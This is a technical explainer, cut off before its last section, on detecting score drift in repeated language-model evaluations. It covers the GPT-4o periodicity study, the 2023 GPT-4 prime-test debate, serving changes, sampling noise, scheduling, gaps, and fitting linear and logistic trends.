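# Testing whether a language model's scores drift over time: trend tests on autocorrelated evaluation series

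## What score drift is and why a fixed model's scores can move

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An evaluation is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Most evaluations run once, and people report the result as if it were a lasting property of the model. A repeated evaluation puts the same questions, with the same settings, to the same named model every few hours or days. Each scheduled run is a time point and usually includes several queries. The average scores at successive time points form a score series. Anyone who collects such a series will want to know whether its average is changing over time.

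Drift is a lasting change in a model's expected score while the model name, settings and test stay fixed. The expected score is the average that an unlimited number of queries at one moment would give. An afternoon dip that recovers every night is a cycle, and a single bad day is a fluctuation. Neither is drift, but either can look like it in a short record. Providers offer some protection by selling access to snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that are supposed to stay unchanged. The running example here is OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave it the same physics problem every three hours for about three months of 2025.

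### The null hypothesis and four statistical terms

The null hypothesis is that the expected score at time t, μ(t), equals the same constant μ at every t, so it does not depend on when anyone queries the model. Tschisgale and Wulff call this time invariance and point out that most research with language models assumes it. A series with a strong daily rhythm but no trend violates time invariance without containing drift, so a trend test checks only one of the ways the hypothesis can fail.

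A model's scores vary even when the model doesn't change. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. Repeated answers to the same question therefore differ, and the resulting variation in scores is called sampling noise. Statistical terms are useful here mainly because they help people avoid mistaking this noise for real change.

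The standard error measures how far an average or a fitted slope would typically land from its true value if someone repeated the study. For an average of n independent answers, it equals the standard deviation of single answers divided by √n. Single scores in the GPT-4o study had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.08 (reconstructed here by assuming the ten answers are independent). The averages at two neighbouring time points can therefore easily differ by 0.1 even if nothing has changed.

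A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The GPT-4o study reported p = 0.303 for its slope, so a series without drift would give a slope at least that far from zero about 30 times in 100. This does not mean there is a 30% probability that the model stayed the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) obtains a p-value by shuffling. It pools responses from two periods, splits the pool at random many times, and calculates the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the one between the actual periods.

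Shuffling assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, breaks that assumption. If a high average at noon makes a high average at three o'clock more likely, the second reading partly repeats the first. Eight such readings hold less information about the day than eight unrelated ones, so the simple formula with √n gives a standard error that is too small.

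A series is stationary if its mean, spread and autocorrelations do not depend on the date. Scores that vary around 0.63 by the same amount in August and October fit this definition, but scores that slide from 0.66 to 0.60 do not. Trend testing is difficult because a stationary series with strong autocorrelation can wander above or below its mean for days, which looks much like the start of a slide.

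Four things can move a model's scores while its name stays the same. The provider may release a new version under that name. Someone may alter the serving system or the software around the model. Server load may change the model's arithmetic. Finally, the evaluators may change the test or its grader. A slope in the scores looks the same whichever of these caused it. The best-known case in the field involved both a new version and a peculiar test.

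### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.1. On the paper's most quoted task, deciding whether a given number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June snapshot of GPT-4 answered only yes or no, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4.

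Those accuracies come from a revised version of the paper, which tested 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The first version tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. If every correct answer is "yes", a model's accuracy will plummet when it switches from habitually guessing "prime" to habitually guessing "composite", even if it could never tell the two apart. They tested 500 composites and found this switch. They considered all four models equally bad at the task.

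We can estimate from the published figures how much the choice of test mattered. If the results on primes carried over from the first version to the revised one, the March accuracy on composites was 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%.

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (published) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| Half primes, half composites (published) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
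| Composites only (reconstruction) | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 points |

The same two snapshots collapse, decline or improve, depending on the mixture of questions. The paper's breakdown of answers supports the assumption behind the last row. June GPT-4 called 49.9% of all the numbers composite correctly and 48.8% wrongly, which leaves 1.2% of the test as primes it got right, or 2.4% of the primes. (Those two shares add up to 98.7%; the paper prints 99.7%.)

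The balanced test partly supports the claim of a decline. Random guessing would score about 50% on it, so the March snapshot could tell some primes from some composites, while the June snapshot could tell hardly any apart. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot may therefore have got 70% of the composites right more by relying on their last digits than by testing whether they were prime.

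They argued more broadly that capability differs from behaviour. A model acquires capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, and cheaper fine-tuning afterwards affects which of them it displays in response to a given prompt. A score series records behaviour on one test, which is still useful because, as they conceded, a developer whose prompts stop working gains little from knowing that the model still has the capability. The coding task was also flawed. Its grader checked only whether the whole output ran as a program, so answers failed when the June snapshot added text around the code.

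Chance in the choice of questions does not explain the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent, and the two runs likewise, gives the difference a standard error of about 2 points (a reconstruction), and the fall is some 17 times that. Yet two dates, however many questions each has, reveal nothing about the path between them. A straight line passes exactly through any two points. So does a step on any day in between, and so does a level series with one bad day in June. More questions do not help. Suppose each date has a passing fluctuation that affects all of its answers alike, with variance v, and that single answers have variance s². With n answers on each date, and fluctuations that are independent of each other, the difference between the dates has variance

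2v + 2s²/n.

Larger n shrinks only the last term, and nobody can estimate v from one reading per date. Only more dates can do that.

Chen and colleagues chose two different snapshots, so they knew that the model version changed between their readings. As Chauvin and colleagues remark, Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore did not test whether a single version stays the same.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

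Chauvin and colleagues tested for such changes on 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities (log probabilities) that the model assigned to the most likely first tokens of its reply. Of the 37 suspected changes they flagged, 34 were on models whose weights are public, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two providers they asked declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. On OpenAI's own endpoint for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, they found no changes between June and December 2025, a period that covers the whole running example.

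That is good evidence against an abrupt replacement of the snapshot, but much weaker evidence against gradual or cyclical change. The method compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them and flagged only very large jumps. A daily cycle affects both windows equally and cancels out, and a slow decline changes scores very little from one day to the next.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can change behind an endpoint while its name stays the same: the weights, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), the inference engine, caching, routing and hardware. The paper's monitor repeatedly samples replies to fixed prompts and compares the distributions. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed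 and that they had moved to another hardware supplier. Changes in how a model is served can also move its scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark results shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the inference software changed.

A fixed model's score can even depend on the date, because many systems insert the current date into a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports a test of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a standard knowledge benchmark with dates from the whole year. The standard deviation of accuracy across dates was 0.78% of the mean, which is only about half a percentage point for a model that scores 65%. Batch size, numerical precision and the type of graphics processor each had a smaller effect.

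Anthropic's incidents of August and September 2025 show how the effect of a serving fault can change over time. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page, dates one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a growing impact from August 29. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which restates Anthropic's later technical account, the bug at first sent 0.8% of requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine change in load balancing, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Two other bugs, both from late August, corrupted the choice of tokens on some of Google's TPU chips. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

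Dilution may be part of the reason. If misrouted requests scored 10 points lower (an invented figure), the average would fall by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points at the peak. A team that ran its test on August 1 and October 1 would have missed the episode, while one that ran it on August 1 and August 31 might have reported a decline. Faults in software further from the model can also change scores. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from the spring of 2026, describes faults in its coding product that did not affect the programming interface.

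### Server load

Users have long suspected that models get worse at busy hours, and Tschisgale and Wulff offer a hypothesis for how this could happen. Demand peaks in working hours and on weekdays, which slows the replies. To keep them fast, a provider could shorten prompts, send some requests to a quantized copy of the model, or restrict the vocabulary from which the model samples. Each of these saves time but can lower the quality of the replies. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that their data do not establish the cause.

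Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), that it never lowers the quality of its models because of heavy demand, the time of day or server load. This denial doesn't cover the model in the GPT-4o study, which belongs to another company. Load can also affect a model's answers without a deliberate policy. For example, one of the two token bugs gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

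Servers process requests in groups called batches, which tend to be larger when the server is busier. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, add numbers in an order that depends partly on batch size. The same request can therefore yield slightly different token probabilities depending on how many other requests are processed with it. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the unexplained variation in model outputs to this effect of batch size.

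He's team asked a Qwen model for 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, so all the completions should have matched. They got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every completion, but then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the team rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even after some tuning.

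Numerical effects can change a model's wording without changing its average score. If batch sizes vary in the same way all year, these effects only add scatter. They cause drift only if load has a trend and the flipped tokens favour either wrong or right answers. A daily cycle in load could produce a cycle in scores. Reported effect sizes differ widely. *Instability Floors* (2026) cites accuracy swings of up to nine points between hardware and batch configurations, but hour-to-hour changes within one service may be far smaller. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the numerical effect significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1, so a test with many close calls between tokens is more exposed than an easy one. Chauvin and colleagues note that at temperatures above zero, the randomness of sampling far outweighs the numerical effect.

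The GPT-4o study ran at a temperature of 1, so batch arithmetic seems unlikely to explain any large movement in its scores, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the batches. Tschisgale and Wulff propose checking indirectly by running the same series on a locally hosted model whose server has no other users. If load causes the daily and weekly pattern, the pattern should weaken or disappear there.

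## Collecting a series that a trend test can use

A comparison with a locally hosted model has to run at the same time as the main series. Most other choices in a drift study are just as hard to make afterwards, because an evaluator can quickly redo a regression but can't collect scores for past dates.

### The GPT-4o series

Tschisgale and Wulff used a multiple-choice question of intermediate difficulty from the German Physics Olympiad. It describes two identical batteries and two identical bulbs and makes four statements, A to D, about how long the bulbs will burn when connected in different ways. Only D is correct, but the format allows several correct answers. In pilot tests, GPT-4o's success rate was not close to 0 or 1, so it had room to move in either direction.

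Each statement earns 0.25 points for a correct decision, which means selecting D or leaving out A, B or C. The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The rule is generous, because a reply that selected nothing would earn 0.75 and flipping a coin for each statement would average 0.5. The study's mean score of 0.632 means that about two and a half decisions out of four were correct, not that 63% of the answers were fully correct. (The paper's illustration gives the reply "B, D" a score of 0.5, but under the stated rule it earns 0.75, since only the decision on B is wrong.) A trend test can work with almost any scoring rule, provided the rule stays the same throughout the series.

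The queries went to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through OpenAI's programming interface, at a temperature of 1. The system prompt told the model that it was a physics expert and asked for a detailed solution and a final answer in JSON, a text format that software can read. The schedule was ten queries every three hours from 06:00 on August 5, 2025 to 21:00 on October 31, German summer time, for a total of 702 time points. A technical fault left nine of these without data, from 06:00 on October 1 to 06:00 the next day. The other 693 produced 6,930 valid responses.

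### What to freeze

The model should be the only thing that can change, so an evaluator should request a dated snapshot rather than a general name such as "gpt-4o". The full text of the prompts, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the software that sends the requests must stay the same. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that scoring always be comparable but allows evaluators to adapt prompts when they want to find the best that each model can do. Evaluators should not adapt prompts during a drift study, because a better prompt introduced in week five would look like an improvement in the model.

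Tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out a task, have many more parts to hold constant. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports how scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, depend on the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. If an evaluator's test machines get busier over the autumn, the scores could show a trend even if the model hasn't changed. Web search is even harder to hold constant, because the web changes daily and may come to include the answers.

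Setting the temperature to zero would not remove all the noise, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between runs even at temperature zero. The setting also changes how the average score responds to small shifts in token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a small shift changes the average slightly. At temperature zero, the same shift may have no effect, or it may change the most probable token and alter all ten answers at once. With only a few questions, the series would stay flat for long periods and occasionally jump.

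Tschisgale and Wulff's grader compares the selected letters with an answer key, so it cannot drift. Free-text answers often need a second model as a judge, and if a provider hosts that model, its behaviour may change as well. A team can store every response and grade the whole series at the end, in random order, with one version of the judge, so that any change in the judge during grading adds noise but no trend. A team that needs results every day can instead regrade a fixed sample of old responses alongside the new ones and check whether the old responses' scores change, which would show that the judge has changed.

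### How many items and how many repeats

An item is a single question in an evaluation. Items differ in difficulty, and whether this difference adds noise depends on whether the evaluator keeps using the same ones. Suppose each time point uses K items and asks each of them R times. Let D be the variance of the items' expected scores, and let w be the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. If the evaluator draws new items from a large pool every time, the average score at a time point has variance

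(D + w/R)/K.

With the same K items every time, D drops out and the variance is

w/(KR).

When every time point uses the same items, a hard item lowers every average by the same amount, so it affects the level of the series but not its change over time. For example, if a model answers half the items correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the variance between items (D) is 0.09 and the average variance within an item (w) is 0.15. With 100 items and ten repeats of each, the standard error of a time-point average is 0.032 if the items are new each time and 0.012 if they are fixed. With new items, no number of repeats can bring the standard error below 0.030.

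The same two kinds of variance appear in ordinary benchmark statistics. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables of data, and the other has logical arguments to check. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. A score series built on the table questions would therefore contain less sampling noise at the same average. However, a model's score on an item it almost always gets right barely changes when the model changes slightly.

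A trend in scores on a fixed set of questions may not hold for other questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The GPT-4o series measures benchmark accuracy on a single question. The series would shift if the model became more or less likely to select several options, even if its physics ability stayed the same, and it might not shift if the model's programming ability changed. Collecting data for longer makes the estimate for this question more precise but adds no information about other questions. In the prime-number test of 2023, the choice of questions strongly affected the result.

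Asking ten items once each would be about as noisy as asking one item ten times, provided that w is similar, because K and R enter the formula for fixed items only as the product KR. Some repetition is still useful, because a single answer per item gives no direct measure of the sampling noise at a time point. Asking ten items twice each would provide that measure and a broader test, with twice as many queries as Tschisgale and Wulff used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing the number of items by power analysis, a calculation of how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size. A small trial run can supply the value of w that this calculation needs.

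### Sampling noise and real movement

The variance of a score series has two parts. With one item and R repeats,

V = w/R + B,

where V is the variance of the time-point averages and B is the variance of the model's expected score over time. B covers everything that the answers at one time point have in common, including drift, cycles and passing faults. To estimate w from the individual scores, an evaluator calculates the variance within each time point and averages the results. Subtracting w/R from V then leaves an estimate of B.

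Tschisgale and Wulff do not report this split, but it can be reconstructed from their published figures. Their standard deviation of 0.260 for single scores gives a variance of 0.0676, and dividing by the ten repeats gives sampling noise of 0.00676. For V, the six powers in their table of periodic components add up to 0.001392, which they put at 20.3% of the series' variance. This implies a variance of 0.001392/0.203 = 0.00686. That figure includes the nine missing time points, which add no variation because they were filled with the overall mean. Without them, V is 0.00686 × 702/693, or about 0.00695.

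The two variances differ by only 0.00019, a little under 3% of V, and real movement accounts for that difference. This estimate needs a small correction because the standard deviation of 0.260 comes from all 6,930 scores together, so it already includes B. Solving w + B = 0.0676 and w/10 + B = 0.00695 gives w = 0.0674 and B = 0.00021, which is 3.0% of V.

The estimated share of real movement is 3%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because a variance calculated from n independent readings has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), or 5.4% for 693 readings. The data are therefore compatible with any share from zero to slightly above 10%. The 20.3% that Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to periodic components is hard to reconcile with that range. Their data and code are public on the OSF research repository, so a direct calculation from the individual scores could replace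 the reconstruction.

Scores can drift even when B is small. A steady decline of total size Δ adds only Δ²/12 to the variance of a series, so a decline of 0.05 over the three months would add 0.00021, as much as the whole estimate of B. A trend test gets its power from the order of the readings, which a comparison of variances ignores.

The same figures show what further repeats would achieve. The table is a reconstruction that assumes w = 0.0674 and B = 0.00021 are accurate.

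| Repeats per time point | Variance from sampling noise | Standard error from sampling noise | Real movement as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0674 | 0.260 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.082 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.0017 | 0.041 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.026 | 24% |

Tschisgale and Wulff conclude that studies may often need more than ten repeats. That is sound advice for studying a particular afternoon, but for a trend over months, the total number of queries matters more than the number at each time point. Eighty queries a day produce the same sampling noise in the daily average whether they are split into eight runs of ten or two runs of forty, but eight runs cover the day better.

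### The schedule

Time points should be evenly spaced, because the usual formulas for autocorrelation treat every step in a series as the same length of time. A common programming mistake is to start each run three hours after the last one finished. If each run took two minutes, the schedule would slip by 16 minutes a day and by more than 23 hours over a study as long as the GPT-4o one. The start times would move through the whole day, and a daily cycle in the scores could then look like a slow trend. A scheduler that starts runs at fixed clock times avoids this.

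Those times should be in UTC, which has no summer time. Tschisgale and Wulff give all their times in German summer time, but Germany put its clocks back on October 26, 2025. If their program followed the local clock, the runs of the last five days or so took place an hour later than labeled, and one interval lasted four hours instead of three. We can't tell from the number of time points whether this happened, because it is 702 either way.

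Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data for a whole number of weeks, at least daily and ideally hourly. Their own series lasted 12 weeks and 3.75 days. The 30 surplus time points all fall between a Tuesday and a Friday, so the average gives weekdays slightly too much weight. Dropping those points would leave 672, or 56 for each of the 12 weeks. Choosing the end date before the first query is better, because it also prevents anyone from stopping when the scores happen to look interesting.

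### A control series

If scores fall, the cause may be the provider or the evaluator's own equipment. A control series helps to tell which. The evaluator sends the same questions at the same times to a model with public weights, running on a machine that nobody else uses, and grades the answers with the same code. If both series fall in the same week, that suggests a shared cause, such as the grader or a software update. If only the hosted model's scores fall, the provider is the more likely cause. Tschisgale and Wulff did not run a control series.

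The control model needs moderate accuracy on the chosen items, or its scores will have little room to move. It must also stay fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that serving errors are a particular risk when evaluators host models themselves. Bugs in the inference engine, unsuitable quantization and badly configured chat templates (the text format that marks who is speaking) can all lower scores. The network advises checking early results against scores published by the developer or others.

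It is usually better to test the main and control series separately than to subtract one from the other, unless they share substantial movement. If both contain the same amount of independent noise, their difference has twice the variance, and the standard error of its slope is about 41% larger than that of either series alone.

### Failed requests and gaps

When Epoch AI ran open models through many providers, the providers refused some requests because of rate limits, some replies stopped too early, and some requests exceeded a ten-minute limit. For that comparison, Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its public benchmark results, it makes sure that no errors remain, except in extreme cases.

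Counting failed requests as zero mixes the quality of the answers with the reliability of the service. If 2% of requests began to fail, an average of 0.632 would drop by about 0.013 without any change in the answers. Leaving failures out can also bias the average, because long answers are more likely to time out. If long answers also tend to be better, the average of the remaining ones will be too low. It is safest to record failures as a separate series and to test the scores both with failures left out and with failures counted as zero. Any retry should follow within minutes, since a retry hours later belongs to a different time point.

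The log should contain every prompt and response, the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. To help explain drift, it should also record the start and end time of each request, the number of retries and any error message. These records let an evaluator check whether a fall in scores coincided with slower replies or a new version of the code.

Sometimes a whole time point is missing. Tschisgale and Wulff filled their nine gaps with the overall mean, on the grounds that so small a share of the data could hardly affect the results. The arithmetic supports them. Each filled value sits exactly at the mean, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations but still counts as a reading. This lowers the variance of the series by 1.3%. It also pulls autocorrelations towards zero. At a lag of one week, 18 of the 646 pairs of readings include a filled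 value, which weakens the autocorrelation by about 1.5%. A real slope would shrink by about 0.4%. (All three figures are reconstructions.)

Larger gaps do more damage. For independent readings, filling with the mean multiplies the standard error of the average by the share of time points observed. If a quarter of the time points were missing, the standard error would be 25% too small and false alarms would become more common. Linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across each gap, also creates autocorrelation that the data never had, because neighbouring filled values resemble each other.

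Econometricians have studied how to handle missing readings when computing HAC standard errors, which stay valid in large samples despite autocorrelation and unequal variance. These standard errors depend on autocovariances, the average products of deviations a given number of steps apart. Datta and Du, in *Nonparametric HAC Estimation for Time Series Data with Missing Observations*, recommend leaving the missing values out and compare two ways of calculating the autocovariances. Their Equal Spacing method closes the gaps and treats the remaining readings as consecutive. Their Amplitude Modulated method keeps the original timeline and sets any product that involves a missing reading to zero. Both methods divide by the number of observed readings and leave the fitted slope unchanged.

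In Datta and Du's simulations, with half the readings missing, linear interpolation produced far more false alarms than either Equal Spacing or Amplitude Modulated. Equal Spacing did better when autocorrelation was strong. With a standard lag length and series spanning 360 time points, Amplitude Modulated, which keeps the timeline, did better at autocorrelations of 0.3 or less. The GPT-4o series probably falls in that range. If real movement makes up only 3% of its variance and the sampling noise is independent between time points, its autocorrelation cannot be much above 0.03. Keeping the timeline also helps where cycles are possible, because closing the 27-hour gap in October would treat some readings 51 hours apart as if they were 24 hours apart.

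Rho and Vogelsang (2018), in *Heteroskedasticity Autocorrelation Robust Inference in Time Series Regressions with Missing Data*, also advise keeping missing time points in the series. The evaluator enters zero for every variable at those points, including the constant, the date and the score, so that the row holds its place without affecting the fitted line. Entering zero for the score alone would make the model appear to have failed completely. They also recommend significance thresholds that account for where the gaps are. To find these thresholds, a program draws observed rows at random with replacement, places them in the observed positions, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats the procedure many times. Their theory does not cover explanatory variables with a trend, such as the date, so a drift study would need to adapt the procedure, for example by leaving the dates in place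 and shuffling only the scores.

Both papers assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. This is usually true when the evaluator's own scheduler fails. It may not be true when requests time out during a provider's busiest hours, because the lost answers could have been worse than the rest. Neither method can correct for that.

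## Fitting a straight line and reading its slope

After dealing with the gaps, an evaluator has a list of dates and average scores, and the usual next step is to draw a straight line through them. The model behind the line is

y_t = α + βt + u_t,

where y_t is the average score at time point t, α sets the level, and β is the change in the expected score from one time point to the next. The error u_t covers everything else, including sampling noise, cycles and passing faults. Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the readings. Its slope is

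b = Σ(t − t̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the time index and the scores.

Each reading affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle of the study. In a series as long as the GPT-4o one, scores 0.1 too low on the last day would lower the end of the line by about 0.007 relative to its start. The same error on a day in the middle would leave the slope almost unchanged.

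A slope per time point is awkward to read. If GPT-4o's score had fallen by 0.05 over the three months, the slope would have been −0.00007 per three-hour step. Total drift, the slope times the length of the window, is easier to judge because it is in score points. With T time points it is bT. (Strictly, there are only T − 1 steps from the first reading to the last, but with 702 readings the difference is negligible.)

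Tschisgale and Wulff report the slope's t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, but not the slope itself. Their value of −1.01 means the slope was about one standard error below zero. To convert that into score points, we need to know the standard error.

### The standard error of total drift

Suppose for now that the errors are independent and all have standard deviation σ. The standard error of b is then σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)². For evenly spaced readings that sum is T(T² − 1)/12, or about T³/12. Multiplying the slope by T multiplies its standard error by T as well, so

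SE(total drift) ≈ T × σ√(12/T³) = σ√(12/T).

The overall average of the same series has a standard error of σ/√T, so the estimate of total drift is about three and a half times as uncertain. Subtracting the average of the first half from the average of the second half and doubling the result also estimates total drift if the trend is linear. This cruder method has a standard error of 4σ/√T, only about 15% larger than that of the fitted line.

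For the GPT-4o series, σ is about 0.083, the square root of the variance reconstructed earlier. With T = 702,

0.083 × √(12/702) ≈ 0.011.

If the study's standard error was close to this, a t-statistic of −1.01 corresponds to a total drift of about −0.011, or roughly one point on a 100-point scale. The standard error and the drift are both reconstructions. Tschisgale and Wulff used a standard error that allows for autocorrelation, so their figures may have been somewhat different.

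The formula also shows how to spend a budget of queries. As before, σ² is the sum of sampling noise, w/R, and real movement, B. If B is negligible, the variance of total drift is

12w/(RT) = 12w/N,

where N is the total number of queries. R and T have disappeared except through their product. With w = 0.0674 and 6,930 queries spread evenly over the window, the standard error is 0.0108 for any split. Real movement changes this slightly. If B is 0.00021 and independent from one time point to the next, the standard error is 0.0110 for ten repeats at 693 time points and 0.0124 for a hundred repeats at 69.

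Putting half of the queries at each end of the window would reduce the 12 in the formula to 4, but it would bring back the weakness of a two-date comparison. If the drift is steady, extending the study is a better use of extra queries. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, show that the standard error of a slope per unit of time is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2. Doubling the number of months at the same daily rate therefore makes the estimated change per month 2.8 times as precise, while doubling the number of queries in the same months makes it only 1.4 times as precise.

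### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A straight line can leave the range of possible scores. If a model's accuracy rose from 97% to 99% in three months, the line would reach 101% three months later. A logistic trend avoids this by making the log-odds linear in time:

log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = α + βt,

where p_t is the expected score at time t. The score then changes by about βp(1 − p) per step, so it moves fastest near 0.5 and flattens out near 0 and 1. In the example, the logistic trend would reach 99.7%.

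When scores are far from 0 and 1, a straight line and a logistic curve give nearly the same trend. If GPT-4o's expected score had fallen from 0.657 to 0.607, a logistic curve through those two values would never differ from the straight line by more than about 0.0004, which is far too small to detect. A straight line is adequate when average scores are between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 and drift is modest, and it gives the drift directly in score points. A logistic trend is better when scores are close to 0 or 1 or when the change is large.

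Some tests have a floor above zero. On questions with one right answer out of four, guessing scores 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a logistic curve that levels off at the guessing rate c instead of at zero:

p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−(α + βt))).

A declining model that already scores near chance has little further to fall, and fitting a curve without that floor would make this limit look like a slowing decline.

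The variance of pass/fail scores also depends on their average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of a single pass/fail answer as p(1 − p), so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.16. The least-squares slope is still a fair estimate of the trend, but the equal-variance formula for its standard error is no longer exact.

Miller warns against using p(1 − p) as the variance of scores that can take fractional values. In the GPT-4o study it would give single answers a standard deviation of 0.48, but Tschisgale and Wulff observed 0.26. Averaging the four right-or-wrong decisions in each reply before running the regression, as the study did, avoids having to assume that they are independent. If they were, the variance of a reply's score could not exceed 0.632 × 0.368/4 = 0.058, but the observed variance is 0.068. The decisions must therefore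 tend to be right or wrong together, and a logistic regression that treated them as independent would give standard errors at least 7% too small (a reconstruction).

### Several items in one regression

With K items, each item can have its own level while all share one slope:

y_kt = α_k + βt + u_kt.

The α_k are item effects. If every item appears equally often at every time point, including them gives exactly the same slope as fitting the time-point averages. They matter when the mix of items changes. In the earlier example, the model gets half the items right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its average is 0.60. If a fifth of the answers to the hard items are missing by the end of the study, the average of the remaining answers rises to 0.63, although the model hasn't changed. Including item effects removes this false trend, provided the missing answers would have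 scored like the remaining answers to the same items.

Item effects also matter for the standard error when the regression uses individual answers. Miller points out that when the aim is to estimate a model's general skill, treating repeated answers to one question as independent is wrong and usually makes the standard error too small. For a slope on fixed items, however, leaving out item effects makes the standard error too large, because the regression counts differences in difficulty as noise. In the example above, it would be about 26% too large.

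In a logistic regression, adding item effects changes the slope even if no answers are missing. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.5 on every item. The easy items drop from 0.90 to 0.85 and the hard ones from 0.30 to 0.21, so the average drops from 0.60 to 0.53. A logistic trend fitted to that average would fall by only 0.30 in log-odds. Both numbers are correct, but 0.5 is the change on each item and 0.30 is the change in the average, so it is best to convert the result back into score points. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this for an experiment on people using language models. It fits a linear model with question effects to continuous scores and a logistic one to pass/fail scores, then reports the pass/fail results as differences in probability. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a similar logistic model, with a term for each question, to compare several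 language models' yes/no answers about 200 papers. A drift study could use the same model with the date in place of the terms for different language models.

To judge how far the slope applies to other questions, an evaluator can fit a separate slope to each of the K items. The standard deviation of these slopes divided by √K gives a standard error that includes the noise from the choice of questions, which Wang (2025) calls data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. But a bad week that lowers scores on all the items shifts every slope by a similar amount, so this standard error captures little of that shared change.

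### Errors that carry over

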